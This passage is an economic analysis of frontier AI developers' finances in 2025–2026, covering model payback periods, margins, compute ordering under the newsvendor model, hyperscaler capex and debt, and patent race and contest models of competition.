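GPT-5 compares less favourably with its research costs. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025. They assume that work on GPT-5 began only after its predecessor, o3, was released in April. OpenAI spent about $5 billion of the year's total between that release and GPT-5's launch, and made $2 billion of gross profit afterwards. At the same monthly profit, GPT-5 would have needed about ten months to pay back the $5 billion.

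Sevilla and colleagues varied their assumptions in a simulation and got 90 per cent intervals of 25 to 45 per cent for the gross margin and −30 to +10 per cent for the margin after staff, marketing and administration. Even a gross margin of 45 per cent would mean a gross profit of only about $2.7 billion, so errors in the running costs don't change the conclusion.

Deciding which research to charge to GPT-5 matters much more. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models probably contributed to GPT-5, and including some of the research behind them would raise its cost. Some of the spending between April and August will have helped later models, so excluding that share would lower the cost. How to assign the cost of failed experiments isn't obvious either.

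The same figures also give a profit if one counts only the cost of final training runs. OpenAI spent about $8.3 billion on research compute in 2025, including about $2.9 billion in the four months before GPT-5. If only a minority of that $2.9 billion went to final training runs, as in 2024, those runs cost less than $1.5 billion, and $2 billion of gross profit covers them. So a developer's claim that a model paid for itself may be true only if the research is left out. Including the research seems fairer, since OpenAI couldn't have built GPT-5 without it.

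Ending the count in December could also be unfair, because GPT-5.2 was partly a continuation of GPT-5. When Sevilla and colleagues extended the count by three months, gross profit rose to about $4 billion, but development costs rose to over $7 billion. They thought another three months might be enough to break even. GPT-5 probably lost money, but it could have become profitable if it had been in use somewhat longer.

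### Why a model stops earning

A model loses value because customers can get something better, or something equally good for less money, not because it wears out. Patel told Amodei that a developer's margin depends on how good the alternative is.

Rival releases are the most visible reason a frontier model has little time to earn back its cost. Sevilla and colleagues judge that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 after about three months, and OpenAI reportedly rushed out GPT-5.2 in response. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for about four months and held the lead for less time than that. Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models to infrastructure that depreciates very quickly.

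PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a research note for investors, gives a slightly more generous estimate, with leads on benchmarks having a half-life of six to twelve months. If a model's monthly profit *p* halves every *h* months, its total profit is *p* · *h* / ln 2, or about 1.44 · *p* · *h*. GPT-5's gross profit was about $0.5 billion a month, so it would earn $4.3 billion in total with a half-life of six months and $8.7 billion with twelve. It would recover $5 billion in research costs if the half-life were at least seven months, which is within PitchBook's range. This is only a rough guide, since profits may not fade as fast as benchmark leads.

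Developers also undercut their own models. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said its Fable 5.1 model, released in September 2026, cut the cost of typical workloads by about 25 per cent compared with Fable 5, and the saving per task with Opus 5.5 was larger. Few customers then have a reason to pay the old price for the old model. Anthropic says it preserved its margins because the new models are also cheaper to run. Falling prices therefore hurt a developer that stops improving its models much more than one that keeps improving them.

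Open-weight models also limit what AI companies can charge. Their makers publish the numbers that make up the model, so any company with enough chips can run it and sell access. Competition between these sellers pushes the price towards the cost of running the model, which leaves little money for research. In the spring of 2026, DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro cost about $3.48 per million tokens of output at its normal price, while Anthropic charged $25 for Opus 4.7. Many customers paid about seven times as much for a better model, but once an open-weight model catches up with a company's previous flagship, the company can charge little extra for that flagship.

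Some rivals catch up by training on a leading model's answers. According to Mint, Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and these customers probably include other AI developers training in this way. That share comes to around $2 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for nine months. If those developers are among the customers, part of a model's revenue comes from companies that are shortening the time it can earn money.

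*Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. This fits with rapid depreciation, but it overstates how fragile the revenue is. When a customer moves from one Claude model to the next, their spending counts as revenue for the new model, though they might have stayed with the old one if Anthropic had released nothing.

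PitchBook makes a related objection. Large firms that have built Claude into their own systems still face switching costs when a rival model beats it on a benchmark. The leading models also differ in what they do well, as Amodei stresses. So a model can keep earning money after it loses its lead, most clearly from big business customers.

### The margins of 2026

Sevilla and colleagues studied a company with hundreds of millions of free users in late 2025. Anthropic's figures for 2026 look far better, but the published margins don't all measure the same thing. The figures below come from Sevilla and colleagues and Tom's Hardware, except the two marked as calculated, which are derived from those sources' numbers.

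| Company and period | Costs taken off | Left from each dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August–December 2025 | inference for all users | about 30 cents |
| OpenAI, 2025 | inference for paying users only | about 66 cents (calculated) |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | serving paying customers | 12 cents |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | serving paying customers | 85 cents |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | serving paying customers and free users | about 81 cents (calculated) |
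| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | serving paying customers, partner fees and marketing | 66 cents |

The difference between OpenAI's 30 cents and Anthropic's 85 mostly reflects OpenAI's larger share of free users. With free users left out of both, the figures are 66 and 85 cents. Within a year, Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold while the cost of serving its customers only a little more than doubled. Cheaper inference explains some of this, and Tom's Hardware suggests that Anthropic's shortage of compute also played a part. Such a shortage also makes it easier to keep prices high, an advantage that will shrink as new data centres open. Anthropic warns investors that margins may fall when new hardware arrives before the revenue it will support.

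Anthropic had $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025. At most $2.8 billion of that went to serving paying customers, leaving about $9.9 billion for research, staff, marketing and everything else. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in revenue left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, which was enough to cover that $9.9 billion.

This test overstates the surplus in one way, because it leaves out research behind those sales that took place in early 2026. Adding all of that half-year's non-serving compute, at least $5.9 billion, would turn the surplus into a shortfall, but it would also count spending on models that customers could not yet buy. On balance, Amodei's claim looks right for Anthropic's recent models but wrong for GPT-5.

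Anthropic's results for whole quarters are much closer to zero. It lost about $1.7 billion from operations in the first quarter of 2026, made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second, and lost $567 million in the third. Nolan notes that the third-quarter loss includes $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations, which used no cash. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic prefers an adjusted figure that also excludes share-based pay, and by that measure its margin fell from 19 to 15 per cent. Excluding share-based pay is harder to defend, since employees would presumably want cash instead. thezvi still calls the company profitable, because its operations bring in more cash than they use.

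Amodei puts little weight on such results. He told Patel that a developer orders compute before it knows demand, so a year's profit mostly reflects the error in its demand forecast. For example, a developer might spend $100 billion on compute and plan to use half of it to serve customers, expecting $150 billion in revenue. If the forecast is right, it makes a $50 billion profit. If demand is lower, it earns less that year but can use the spare chips for research, which produces better models. If demand is higher, profit rises, but serving customers takes compute away from research.

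A profitable quarter can therefore be a sign of too little compute. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expects Anthropic to have perhaps one or two more profitable quarters, followed by losses, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

OpenAI probably hasn't reached even this point. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* puts OpenAI's annual revenue run rate near $50 billion in October 2026, though reports differ. OpenAI planned to spend about that much on compute alone this year, and if its sales grew during the year, its full-year revenue will be below the October rate.

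### If a developer stopped training

If existing models are profitable to run, a developer could in principle stop training new ones and collect the money. Patel thought this would work for about two months, after which the company would no longer have the best model and its margins would vanish. Amodei agreed that such a company would fall behind and lose its customers. According to the essay on the Cheeky Pint interview, open-weight models will probably catch up and offer the same abilities for much less.

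Two months seems too short. OpenAI's sales kept growing after Gemini 3 Pro appeared, and a bank that has spent a year connecting Claude to its systems won't remove it within weeks. But the direction is hard to dispute, and the developer would be giving up a business that is still growing very quickly.

If every developer stopped developing new models at once, nobody would be overtaken, so current models could go on earning for years, and even GPT-5 might have paid for its research. Developers would still compete on price, but Amodei expects them to keep some profit because few companies can afford to enter the industry. He refers to the Cournot model, in which a small number of firms each decide how much to produce, given what the others produce, and prices settle above cost.

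He doesn't think developers need an agreement to get there. Compute has been growing about threefold a year, and the economy can't grow that fast, so spending on each new model must eventually level off. In the earlier formula, *g* then falls towards 1 and the yearly losses end. Patel doubted that this would produce a comfortable steady state. He argued that even with flat spending, a developer earns a margin only while its model is better than the alternatives, so it has to keep making progress forever. The disagreement depends on how different the leading models remain once they stop getting bigger, and Patel is right if customers see them as interchangeable.

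Investors are paying for models that don't exist yet. Suppose Anthropic had ended all research in September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, and if it still kept 66 cents of each dollar after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, it would initially earn about $11.2 billion a quarter. If that amount halved every six months, the existing models would earn about $32 billion more in total. If it halved only every five years, which would be very surprising for an AI model, they would earn about $320 billion.

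These totals are too high because they exclude salaries and the large compute contracts. Even with the roughly $240 billion in cash that Anthropic held after its listing, the more generous case comes to only about $560 billion, while investors valued the company at around $2 trillion.

Expected profit therefore drives the loop. Sevilla and colleagues point out that investors in fast-growing companies have accepted losses in expectation of later profit before: Uber accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years of losses before its first profitable year in 2023. Realised revenue still matters a great deal, partly as evidence of future profit. Amodei explained that a developer that put all its compute into training and served no customers could not raise money for the next year's compute.

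Realised profit seems to affect scaling much less than expected profit does. OpenAI roughly tripled its planned compute spending for 2026 after a year of heavy losses and a flagship model that probably never earned back its research costs. Anthropic's compute spending grew nearly fourfold in the year to June 2026, while its operating result moved from a large loss to roughly break-even. The two companies expanded at about the same speed despite having very different margins.

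## Committing to data centres before the revenue exists

A frontier developer orders its data centres one to two years before it knows what customers will buy, and some inputs take even longer to get. The credit rating agency Moody's found that buyers had already booked almost all of the 2027 and 2028 supply of memory chips for AI systems, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. Connecting to the electricity grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe.

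Ordered capacity also arrives late. 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！* reports that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, instead of the $50 billion it had planned, because other cloud companies hadn't yet delivered some of the capacity they had promised it. A developer that orders capacity two years ahead may still not have enough when customers need it.

Companies that own their data centres can build first and decide later how many chips to install, because a building can last for decades while chips go out of date within a few years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that about 65 per cent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. Microsoft put about three quarters of its capex into short-lived equipment such as chips; a year earlier, the share was half.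 A developer that rents finished capacity is less able to wait, because it contracts for the building and the chips together.

### Ordering too much, or too little

In February 2026, Amodei explained to Patel why Anthropic doesn't order enough compute to serve the growth it hopes for. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Anthropic could order $1 trillion of compute a year, starting at the end of 2027, to match. But if it did so and revenue came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

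A small forecasting error is enough to cause this. Revenue would reach $800 billion if it grew 8.9-fold a year instead of tenfold. If it grew fivefold, it would reach only $250 billion, a quarter of the compute bill. Amodei assumed the order would run for five years and cost $5 trillion in total, so the bills would continue after one bad year.

The company in this example has no reserves and spends every dollar it expects to earn on compute. If it had ordered $500 billion of compute instead, it could have paid for it from $800 billion in revenue. Amodei made a similar point when he called Anthropic's margins the buffer between buying too much and buying too little. He wanted to order enough for strong growth, but not for the full tenfold increase, and accepted that Anthropic might have to turn customers away.

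In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue and usage grew at a rate that would have meant 80-fold growth over a year, while the company had planned for tenfold, according to *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Despite the title, growth in the quarter itself was about threefold. The tenfold plan allowed for 1.8-fold, so after three months demand was about 70 per cent higher than Anthropic had prepared for.

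Anthropic strictly limited how much developers could use Claude and moved towards charging by usage, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Some subscribers said they were cancelling, but the compute shortage wasn't the only cause, since bugs had also made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, work badly for several weeks.

In May, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre owned by Musk's SpaceXAI, which gave it over 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. On the day of the deal, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on most paid plans and stopped tightening them at busy times, which is good evidence that a lack of chips had caused the limits. An analyst estimated that the deal would bring SpaceX $3 billion to $4 billion a year. The deal also left Anthropic relying on a competitor for part of its chip supply, even though Musk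 had earlier called the company "misanthropic and evil".

The shortage also led to much larger long-term orders. In April, Anthropic arranged up to five gigawatts of capacity with Amazon and another five with Google and Broadcom. (The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw; Colossus 1 draws about 0.3 gigawatts.) By the third quarter, Anthropic's growth had slowed to a pace of 4.6-fold a year, so a plan for tenfold growth, which had been much too low six months earlier, was now much too high.

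### How much to order

Economists have a standard rule for this kind of decision, called the newsvendor model. A newsvendor buys the day's papers in the morning without knowing how many people will want one. She loses money on every paper she can't sell and misses a profit whenever she runs out.

For a developer, let *c* be the cost of a unit of compute, *p* the price it gets for that unit if a customer wants it, and *v* what the unit is worth to the developer if no customer does. Let *F* be the probability that the units it has ordered so far will be enough to meet demand. If it orders one more, it loses *c* − *v* with probability *F* and gains *p* − *c* with probability 1 − *F*. It should stop ordering when the expected gain no longer exceeds the expected loss:

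(1 − *F*) · (*p* − *c*) = *F* · (*c* − *v*)

*F* = (*p* − *c*) / (*p* − *v*)

If compute sells for twice what it costs and unsold compute is worthless, *F* is 50 per cent, so the developer should order an amount that is as likely to be too large as too small. If the developer can use unsold compute for research worth half of what the compute cost, *F* rises to 67 per cent, and it should expect to have ordered too much two times out of three.

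Suppose the developer thinks demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 10 gigawatts. At 50 per cent it orders 6 gigawatts, and on average 1 gigawatt goes unsold. At 67 per cent it orders 7.3 gigawatts, and on average 1.8 gigawatts go unsold.

When unsold compute has no value, the rule reduces to (*p* − *c*) / *p*, the gross margin. A developer with Anthropic's margin of 85 per cent should therefore order enough compute to have an 85 per cent chance of meeting demand. A developer with OpenAI's margin in late 2025, about 30 per cent after counting the cost of free users, should leave some demand unmet most of the time. These are rough guides, since a margin earned during a shortage may not last.

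A shortage can also cost more than the missed sales. Let *k* be the later profit that a developer loses for each unit of demand it can't serve, because some of those customers leave for good. The rule becomes

*F* = (*p* − *c* + *k*) / (*p* − *v* + *k*)

If *k* equals the cost of a unit of compute, the first example's answer rises from 50 to 67 per cent, the same increase that research produced.

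Unsold compute is still valuable to developers because spare chips go to research, as Amodei told Patel. This leads developers to order more, and when they order too much, the surplus improves their next models and can speed up scaling. Ordering too little has the opposite effect, but under the rule developers make that mistake less often.

The size of this effect depends on *v*. If a unit of spare compute is worth as much for research as it cost, *F* reaches 100 per cent, and the developer should buy all the compute it can get, regardless of the customer demand it expects. Patel argued for something close to this when he asked why a company that expected AI as capable as "a country of geniuses" within a few years would limit its compute purchases at all. Amodei answered that research has diminishing returns. A developer that spends $70 billion on research instead of $50 billion gets 1.4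 times as much compute, but on a logarithmic scale this brings only about 15 per cent of the improvement that a tenfold increase would.

Amodei's answer is convincing for a very large surplus but less convincing for a small one, because Anthropic valued some of its research more than the sales it was turning away.

### What the risk of bankruptcy changes

Under the newsvendor rule, a $1 billion loss exactly cancels a $1 billion gain. That is reasonable for someone who sells papers every day, because good and bad days average out. A bankrupt developer can't order again, so it also loses everything it would have earned later.

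Suppose, in the gigawatt example, that a gigawatt costs $10 billion a year, the low end of Amodei's estimate, and earns $20 billion if customers use it. If they don't, it produces research worth $5 billion. Under the rule, the developer still orders 7.3 gigawatts. Suppose also that the developer is a start-up with $10 billion in reserve. The research brings in no money to pay this year's rent, so the start-up fails if demand falls below about 3.2 gigawatts, which has a probability of 15 per cent.

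Each additional gigawatt in the order raises the probability of bankruptcy by one sixteenth. If the start-up's future is worth $40 billion to its owners, that adds an expected cost of $2.5 billion per gigawatt, and the condition for when to stop becomes

(1 − *F*) · 10 = *F* · 5 + 2.5

*F* is now 50 per cent, so the start-up should order 6 gigawatts, which cuts its risk of bankruptcy to about 6 per cent. A hyperscaler with $100 billion to spare would survive even the lowest demand in the example, so it can order the full 7.3 gigawatts and will, on average, have more compute left over for training.

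Hyperscalers can usually find more uses for surplus capacity, too. In July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that the risk of under-investing in AI was dramatically greater for his company than the risk of over-investing. He said Alphabet could use any excess infrastructure elsewhere in the business. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on a podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. Both companies still had plenty of cash left after paying for their data centres.

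Smaller companies can sometimes rent out a surplus. Musk said he was willing to lease Colossus 1 to Anthropic because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to a newer site, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. But at the time, a competitor was desperate for chips. If demand for AI fell everywhere at once, many companies would have chips to rent out and few would want them, so *v* would be lowest when developers most needed it to be high.

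A start-up also has a reason to order more than a rich company would. Its shareholders keep the gains if the bet succeeds, but if it fails they lose at most what they put in, and lenders and landlords bear the rest. Amodei complained to Patel that some competitors seemed not to have worked through the risks and were "just doing stuff because it sounds cool". He didn't name them, and he has an interest in making Anthropic look prudent. But OpenAI's plan to spend about four times its 2025 revenue on compute in 2026 hardly looks more cautious than Alphabet's plans, so a company's wealth explains how much it can safely order better than how much it actually orders.

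### How the largest buyers pay

Four companies account for much of the spending on data centres. The figures below are from Fitzgerald, except Microsoft's for the third quarter, which 聯合新聞網 reports. The January figure for Microsoft is Fitzgerald's estimate.

| Company | Capex, July–September 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
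| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The third-quarter total was 84 per cent higher than a year earlier. Tom's Hardware put the four companies' capital spending for 2025 at about $410 billion, so their plans for 2026 would raise it by roughly 80 per cent.

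Forecasts of capital spending in 2027 cover different groups of companies, but all show an increase. Moody's expects Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave to spend more than $1 trillion, compared with about $800 billion in 2026. Bank of America expects the hyperscalers to spend up to $1.16 trillion, about $163 billion more than the cash they will have available, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026) reports that JPMorgan, which counts AI-related capex more broadly, expects $1.4 trillion, followed by a levelling off.

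Until recently, these companies could pay for their data centres from what their businesses earned. In the third quarter of 2026, the four companies' cash spending on capex rose 108 per cent from a year earlier, while their cash from operations rose 10.4 per cent, according to a broker's note in 中金在线's *中信建投* (2026). Only Microsoft covered its capex from operations, and together the four spent about $25 billion more than their operations brought in. According to Fitzgerald, they still had $62 billion left after capex over the previous twelve months, but that was 70 per cent less than a year before.

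Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, turned negative in the second quarter of 2026 for the first time in its 22 years as a public company. In the third quarter the shortfall grew to $9.1 billion, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares in the same quarter, as Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* reports. That was more than four times the shortfall, presumably to fund later spending as well.

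In January, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, predicted this shift from cash to debt in its bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026). Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies think are unlikely to default, in the first nine months of the year, according to LaC News24. JPMorgan expects companies worldwide to raise $450 billion for AI through such bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026.

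Bonds are only part of what the same five companies have promised to pay. In mid-2026 they had about $770 billion of debt by Moody's measure, and another $2.8 trillion of commitments that the measure mostly leaves out. About $1 trillion of these commitments is rent for data centres whose leases haven't started. Accounting rules require a company to record a lease as a liability only once it can use the building, so it can promise many years of rent before any of it appears on the balance sheet.

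By the end of September, Alphabet alone had committed $924 billion to future purchases and another $152 billion to leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Together these come to about two years of its revenue. Not all of this is for AI, and the payments will be spread over many years, but Alphabet can't easily cancel the orders if demand weakens.

Meta's new data centres in Louisiana and Texas show how a company can spread the cost. They will cost about $41 billion. Meta is putting in 20 per cent, or about $8 billion, and its partners are supplying the other $33 billion. Meta will then rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029, according to Fitzgerald.

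Outsiders may not see all such promises. Mark Habib, an analyst at the rating agency S&P Global, told reporters it was safe to assume there was more debt than his agency could see, according to iTnews' *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*. Hyperscalers sometimes effectively guarantee data centres for smaller AI companies, so a start-up's large order can put the hyperscaler at risk too.

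### A loan that ends up at Nvidia

A CoreWeave loan shows how circular financing can work. 聯合新聞網's *CoreWeave啟動聯貸案 籌43億美元* reports that the company is seeking US$4.3 billion through a syndicated loan, and iTnews describes CoreWeave as backed by Nvidia.

1. Nvidia supports CoreWeave, a cloud company that buys its chips.
2. Meta signs a contract to rent computing capacity from CoreWeave.
3. A separate company set up by CoreWeave seeks to borrow $4.3 billion for six years, using the Nvidia chips that will serve Meta as collateral.
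4. The borrower spends the money on Nvidia chips for a data centre in Georgia.
5. Meta pays rent, which covers the loan.

At the end of this chain, Nvidia has sold more chips to a customer it helped to finance. The deal is less worrying than a fully circular one, because the $4.3 billion comes from outside lenders and Meta, the final customer, earns most of its money from advertising.

The terms also show that the lenders are relying much more on Meta's rent and the chips than on CoreWeave. The new loan carries interest 3.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate, and its arrangers expect an investment-grade rating. By contrast, CoreWeave's ordinary bonds due in 2032 yield about 16.7 per cent, a level that normally signals financial distress.

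A supplier can have a good reason to finance its customers. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a cloud company, which spends it all on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chip maker has in effect spent only $4 billion on shares with a stated value of $10 billion, and it reports $10 billion in sales. Both companies benefit if the cloud company does well, but if it fails, the chip maker loses its investment and a customer at once. Moody's has warned that companies linked in this way could weaken together in a downturn, according to The Standard's *AI financing driving private credit growth as refinancing risks rise, Moody's says*.

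Circular financing lets a customer order more than its sales or independent investors would support. A cloud company that plans its own construction around such orders can easily overestimate demand.

### Investors' doubts and the replies

By November 2026 many investors thought the companies were spending too much. Bank of America surveyed 169 fund managers between November 6 and 12. The share who said companies were over-investing exceeded the share who said the opposite by a record 38 percentage points, according to Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades*. Just over half expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months. The managers also cut their holdings of technology shares by more than in any month since 2006.

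"Over-investing" here presumably means spending more than will pay off for shareholders, whether or not the spending is good for society. The managers named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk to markets, followed by a hyperscaler struggling with its debts, according to CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*. They answered after several weeks of falling technology shares, which probably made them gloomier.

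Moody's was calmer, expecting no fall in demand for AI compute in 2027. It thought most of the large companies could manage more debt, but worried that a growing share of the risk was moving to banks, private credit funds and other lenders that finance data centres. If cash from operations keeps lagging behind investment, higher borrowing costs could eventually slow the spending, starting with the companies that have the least room for error. S&P had already cut Oracle's rating in July to BBB−, the lowest investment grade, because of its AI spending and what S&P called an uncertain path to profitability.

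The companies reply that customers want the capacity. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts that the company's cloud business could grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. He called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and insisted that Amazon could fund its plan (Fitzgerald). Google's cloud revenue doubled to $31 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years, and plans to pay for growth without outside money after that (聯合新聞網, *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*).

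Rising cloud revenue is the strongest of these replies because it is money from customers rather than a forecast. But Google's quarterly cloud revenue rose by about $15.5 billion from a year earlier, while Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capex in the quarter. Chips bought that quarter should bring in revenue for several years, so the comparison doesn't prove that Alphabet is overspending. Some cloud customers are AI developers funded by investors, including the hyperscalers themselves, so part of the cloud revenue would disappear if those investors lost confidence.

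Some banks disagreed with the gloomy fund managers. Morgan Stanley's strategists called 2027 "the year to embrace risk", and those at Goldman Sachs expected American shares to rise by 17 per cent in a year. Morgan Stanley is also helping to arrange CoreWeave's loan, so it has some financial interest in being optimistic.

Investors worry both about overspending and about companies falling behind by spending too little, according to The Business Times. Alphabet's shares fell more than 10 per cent in after-hours trading on the day it announced its results, even though it had released a new Gemini model that day to counter the impression that it was behind. By late October, none of the four largest spenders had chosen to cut its plans. Microsoft's reduction came from late deliveries, and Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all kept or raised the low end of their spending estimates for the year.

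### Rent that falls due anyway

Suppose two developers each have revenue of $100 billion and costs of $90 billion. The first can reduce all its costs in line with sales. The second has signed contracts that fix $70 billion of its costs. If revenue falls by 20 per cent, the first developer's costs fall to $72 billion, and it still makes a profit of $8 billion. The second can reduce only the remaining $20 billion by 20 per cent, so its costs fall to $86 billion and it loses $6 billion. These results are the same whether a recession, a better rival or a delayed model caused the fall in revenue.

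Anthropic is much closer to the second developer. About $70 billion of its purchase and lease commitments is due within twelve months, and its third-quarter revenue equals $68 billion a year if it holds steady. It would have to pay nearly all its staff and other bills from revenue growth or savings.

Anthropic held roughly $240 billion after its listing. If its revenue stayed at $68 billion a year until the end of 2030, it would take in about $280 billion more. Partner fees and marketing would use about $53 billion at the present rate, leaving around $467 billion. It expects to incur about $447.5 billion of compute commitments over that time. So with no growth, it could just about pay for its compute, but would have only about $20 billion left for four years of salaries and all other expenses.

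Anthropic's present sales can't pay for what it has ordered. Judging the company on present sales alone is harsh, since most observers expect it to keep growing. But a few months of lost growth would hurt it more than they would hurt a company that could return its chips.

Companies that borrow also risk being unable to refinance their debt. Many loans in private credit, where investment funds lend directly to companies, fall due between 2027 and 2029, and Moody's expects weaker borrowers to struggle to replace them at higher interest rates. A cloud company could have customers in every data centre and still fail because no lender would renew its loan. The AI developers renting from it would then lose capacity they were counting on, or have to rent it from a new owner.

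Fixed obligations also limit what a developer can do with surplus computing capacity. While it can pay for idle chips, it can use them to train a larger model, which may speed up its research. When cash is short, it has to find customers for them instead. Because it owes the rent either way, almost any price above the cost of electricity reduces its loss, so it may start a price war.

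## Why competitors spend more than they would alone

A frontier developer's sales depend on its rivals, because some customers will leave if a competitor trains a better model. Each developer therefore has to guess what the others will spend before setting its own budget. Economists began modelling this problem in the late 1970s, starting with companies that race to patent the same invention.

### Patent races

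Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) models several identical firms competing to make one invention. Each firm pays for its research programme once, at the start. A larger programme is likely to succeed sooner, but luck also matters. The first firm to succeed takes the whole prize.

Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion and the interest rate is 10 per cent. A firm that spends $50 billion can expect to succeed in a year, and halving that time would cost four times as much. A firm working alone would spend $8 billion and expect to wait two and a half years. If two firms compete, each spends $12.4 billion, and the first success comes after about a year on average. If five compete, each spends only $7.7 billion because its chance of winning is smaller, but together they spend $38.5 billion, and the first success comes after about six months on average.

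A single owner of all five laboratories would spend just over $5 billion in total and wait about 16 months. The competitors spend seven times as much because each ignores that its success would leave the others with nothing. Loury found that too many firms enter such a race for the same reason.

*Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) compares Loury's model with a similar one that Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1980. Dasgupta and Stiglitz assumed that each firm ignores its own effect on how soon the race ends, as a small firm in a crowded field might. If firms can also enter freely, each research programme is the efficient size, though there may be too many or too few programmes. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, each large enough to affect the others' sales, so Loury's assumption fits it better.

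Firms in both models pay for everything in advance. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) instead had firms pay as they go until one wins, and found that each firm spends faster when it has more rivals. If the costs in the example are yearly rates, going from two firms to five raises each firm's spending from $24 billion a year to $40 billion. But the expected length of the race falls from about nine months to under three, so each firm expects to spend less in total. A developer's data-centre contracts resemble Loury's advance payment, while its salaries and short-term rentals are closer to Lee and Wilde's version. More rivals can therefore raise or lower what each developer spends, but the industry's total rises in both versions of the example.

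Richard Gilbert and David Newbery (1982) studied pre-emption, in which a company spends early to keep a rival out. Suppose a monopolist earns $10 billion a year, but the two companies would each earn $3 billion a year if a rival entered. The monopolist would pay up to $7 billion a year to keep the rival out, and the rival would pay at most $3 billion to get in, so the monopolist outbids the rival. Jennifer Reinganum objected that the result can reverse when success is uncertain. Vickers thought much also depended on who moves first, and found no fully satisfactory way to decide that. Pre-emption is easier to imagine with chips than with ideas, since a rival can't use a chip that another company has already reserved.

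Other economists studied when the company in second place gives up. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) found that in a race with no uncertainty, the winner often behaves as if it had no rival. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) found that a tiny head start can drive a rival out unless the rival has a way to jump ahead. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) added luck at each stage and found that the leader still made more effort than the follower, and that both worked harder as the gap narrowed. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) reached similar conclusions with a two-stage race.

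Laboratory experiments only partially support these predictions. Daniel Zizzo tested the 1987 model in a paper also called *Racing with uncertainty*. Leaders in his experiment did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found that players made the most effort on average when they were tied. So a close race probably raises spending, but a developer that falls behind may well keep competing, especially where the lead changes often.

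### A contest for $300 billion

The patent models are mostly about when somebody wins. The economist Gordon Tullock devised a simpler model that leaves out time and focuses on spending. It describes a contest, a competition in which every participant pays its costs whether or not it wins.

Let *n* equal developers compete for a prize *V*. One developer spends *x* and its rivals together spend *Y*. Its chance of winning is its share of all the spending, so its expected profit is

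*V* · *x* / (*x* + *Y*) − *x*

Another dollar is worth spending as long as it adds more than a dollar to the expected prize. The developer stops where

*V* · *Y* / (*x* + *Y*)² = 1

The developers are all alike, so the rivals' total *Y* is (*n* − 1) · *x*. Substituting this gives

*x* = *V* · (*n* − 1) / *n*²

Together the developers spend *n* times as much, or *V* · (*n* − 1) / *n*. For a prize of $300 billion the results are:

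| Developers | Each spends | Together they spend | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $75 billion | $150 billion | $75 billion |
| 3 | $66.7 billion | $200 billion | $33.3 billion |
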